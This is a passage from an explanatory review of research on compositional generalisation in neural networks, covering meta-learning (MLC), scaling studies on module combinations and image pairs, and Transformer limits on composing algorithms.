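| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translate each word as exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour and so included typical human mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people made them. A better sign of systematicity is that the same network answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer.

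They also tested MLC on SCAN and COGS. They made the episodes for these benchmarks by permuting words, so that the same word had different meanings in different episodes. The table compares MLC's error rates with those of the same kind of Transformer after ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
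| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar words in new positions | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Permuting the words teaches the network to treat them alike, which other designers have achieved by building a symmetry into the architecture. But it doesn't teach the network to handle new sentence structures. MLC got everything wrong on the three structural cases in COGS and on SCAN commands that require longer outputs than those in training.

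### Does meta-learning move the test into the support?

A critic could say that MLC succeeds by making the test in-distribution, and Lake and Baroni largely agree. They conclude that the method works when a new episode is in-distribution relative to the training episodes, even if the episode's query is out-of-distribution relative to its study examples.

In MLC, the prefix consists of the study examples and the query. Lake and Baroni made sure that the test language did not match any training language, even after reordering its rules or exchanging its symbols. The test language was therefore unseen, but the same random generator could still have produced it, so the training loss constrains how the network handles languages like it as a group.

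So the high scores aren't evidence that a network can generalise reliably beyond its training distribution. Bringing the relevant combinations into the distribution is still a good solution for a developer who needs reliable completions, but the developer has to foresee which kinds of generalisation users will need. Lake and Baroni report that their best run could also infer some rules absent from meta-training, but the failures on longer outputs and new structures show that such transfer is limited.

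The languages in MLC are also much simpler than English. Lake and Baroni suggest that developers could alternate ordinary next-word prediction with episodes that introduce new words, but they had not tested this on the full complexity of natural language. Alternating the two would, like instruction tuning, change which prefixes count towards the objective.

### More data, more variety or a larger model

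Early results on scale were mixed. *-CFQ* (2020) found that larger training sets helped with a benchmark of questions about a database, but compositional generalisation remained difficult at every size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, in which larger fine-tuned language models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. In-context learning improved with model size, but smaller fine-tuned models still did better.

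In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report more encouraging results for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention. They built families of tasks in which each task combined a few modules from a larger set. In the main family, each module was a matrix of weights, and a weighted sum of the chosen matrices defined a small network. The perceptron received a task description and an input, and had to predict the small network's output.

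With enough training tasks, the networks generalised to combinations that were not in their training data. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, networks reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on the held-out tasks. Results were similar whether the task description was a list of modules, an instruction in words or a set of examples.

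This may be because the general solution needs a much smaller network than memorisation does. With 32 modules, there are 906,192 ways to choose six, and a network that memorised the answer for each choice would have to be enormous. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can instead approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. In their experiments, larger networks generalised better, even though they can memorise more. They take this as evidence that training tends towards simple solutions, but they have not proved that it always finds the general one.

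Read literally, their definition of compositional generalisation requires every solution that is optimal on the training tasks to be optimal on all tasks. A large multilayer perceptron can't meet this requirement, because it could also memorise a finite set of training tasks and respond arbitrarily to the rest. Their experiments show only that training tends to find the general solution. Scale therefore makes the desired completion more likely, but the training tasks still don't uniquely determine it.

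### Which combinations the data need

Scale helps only if every module appears in training and no group of modules appears only with its own members. Redhardt and colleagues call the second condition connected support. They prove that without it, different task families can produce exactly the same training distribution. A price list that contains only small coffees and large teas has this problem, and neither a larger network nor more copies of the same pairs can solve it. In their experiments, generalisation was poor when either condition failed. It also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

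Experiments on images show the same difference between variety and quantity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise pairs of properties, such as a colour and a shape, and left some pairs out of training. With four times as many images of the same pairs, the networks were still 60 to 80 percentage points less accurate on the missing pairs than on the familiar ones. Accuracy on the missing pairs exceeded 90% on most datasets when training covered more than three quarters of all pairs.

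Uselis and colleagues also prove that a network can need far fewer pairs if it represents each pair as the sum of two vectors, such as one for "red" and one for "square". If these vectors are sufficiently independent, two training pairs per value are enough for a classifier to recognise every other pair. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 pairs out of 10,000. The training pairs must still connect all the colours and shapes, because ambiguity can remain if half the colours occur only with half the shapes. Large pretrained image models only partly had this additive structure. They classified some properties in new pairs with more than 90% accuracy and did much worse on others.

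*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect of variety in a robot that follows commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it succeeded on 29%. The paper attributes the drop to the smaller range of combinations. But the robot learned a third of the possible commands in each case, so with the smaller vocabulary it also had fewer commands to learn from, 16 instead of 60.

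A developer can check the connections in a synthetic dataset by listing its combinations, but nobody has such a list for web text because nobody knows all its parts. Redhardt and colleagues therefore consider it an open question which real-world training distributions support compositional generalisation.

A model's hidden activations may give some warning of failure. Redhardt and colleagues trained linear decoders to identify a task's modules from a network's hidden activations. The decoders worked well on networks that generalised and less well on those that didn't, even when the network's input listed the modules explicitly. In four image generators, how well such decoders worked accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation in success across kinds of prompt, such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". This can help find weak spots, but it can't guarantee success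 on any single prompt.

### Learning the parts separately

Developers might hope to avoid all this by teaching a model the parts of a task and letting it work out how to combine them. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, tested this hope with four hypotheses about how many examples of the combined task a model needs once it has enough data to learn each part:

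| Hypothesis | Examples of the combined task needed |
|---|---|
| H1 | A constant number, such as a few examples in a prompt |
| H2 | Fewer than the hardest part needs |
| H3 | Fewer than all the parts need together |
| H4 | More than all the parts need together |

In one of their tasks, the model has to follow a trail through a list of words and write down the right-hand neighbour of each word it visits. The last two characters of each word on the trail match the first two characters of the next. Some of the neighbours also match one another, which can lead a model onto a false trail. The parts of the task include copying a list, copying it backwards and following the trail without writing down the neighbours.

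Thomm and colleagues trained Transformers with the LLaMA architecture from scratch on the parts and the combined task at the same time. The models learned all the parts perfectly, but they needed about a million examples to learn the combined task, roughly ten times as many as the parts needed together. A model given 300,000 examples got none of the combined problems right. Results on the other three tasks, which included multiplying numbers, also supported the hypothesis that learning a combined task takes more examples than learning all its parts.

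Training on the parts hardly helped. Models trained only on the combined task did about as well, so Thomm and colleagues suspect that the other models also learned it from scratch instead of reusing the parts. Training in the reverse order helped a little more. A model that had already learned the treasure hunt learned one of its parts more quickly, but it still needed 25,000 to 50,000 examples to do that part perfectly.

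These experiments included the combined task in the training data, so they measure how many examples of it a developer has to add, rather than how models complete zero-probability prefixes. By the time the models succeeded, the loss constrained their answers directly, so the final accuracy is not evidence that knowing the parts is enough for the combined task.

Thomm and colleagues also prove that, on some series of problems, networks that memorise their training data need vastly more examples than an ideal learner would. In their proof, the training data contain a hidden problem that is computationally hard, and a network that stops improving once it has memorised the data hasn't done enough computation to solve it. The result applies to specially constructed problems as their size grows without limit, so it doesn't explain the tenfold gap on the treasure hunt.

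Thomm and colleagues tested whether pretrained models could solve treasure hunts from instructions and a few examples in a prompt. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro solved none, even when the prompt included worked steps. On a related task, GPT-4 reached 42% with a detailed procedure that the researchers wrote by hand. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 70% of the treasure hunts when the prompt described the procedure, but could not infer the task from examples alone. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Still, the jump from zero to 70% suggests that writing out intermediate steps can help a model combine skills it already has.

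The most efficient learner in the study by Thomm and colleagues was a simple search program rather than a neural network. They gave it the parts as ready-made operations, and it adjusted 121 discrete settings that controlled how to combine them. It learned the treasure hunt perfectly from a single example. One example was enough to identify the right combination because the program could do little except combine the operations it had been given. However, someone first had to know which operations the task required.
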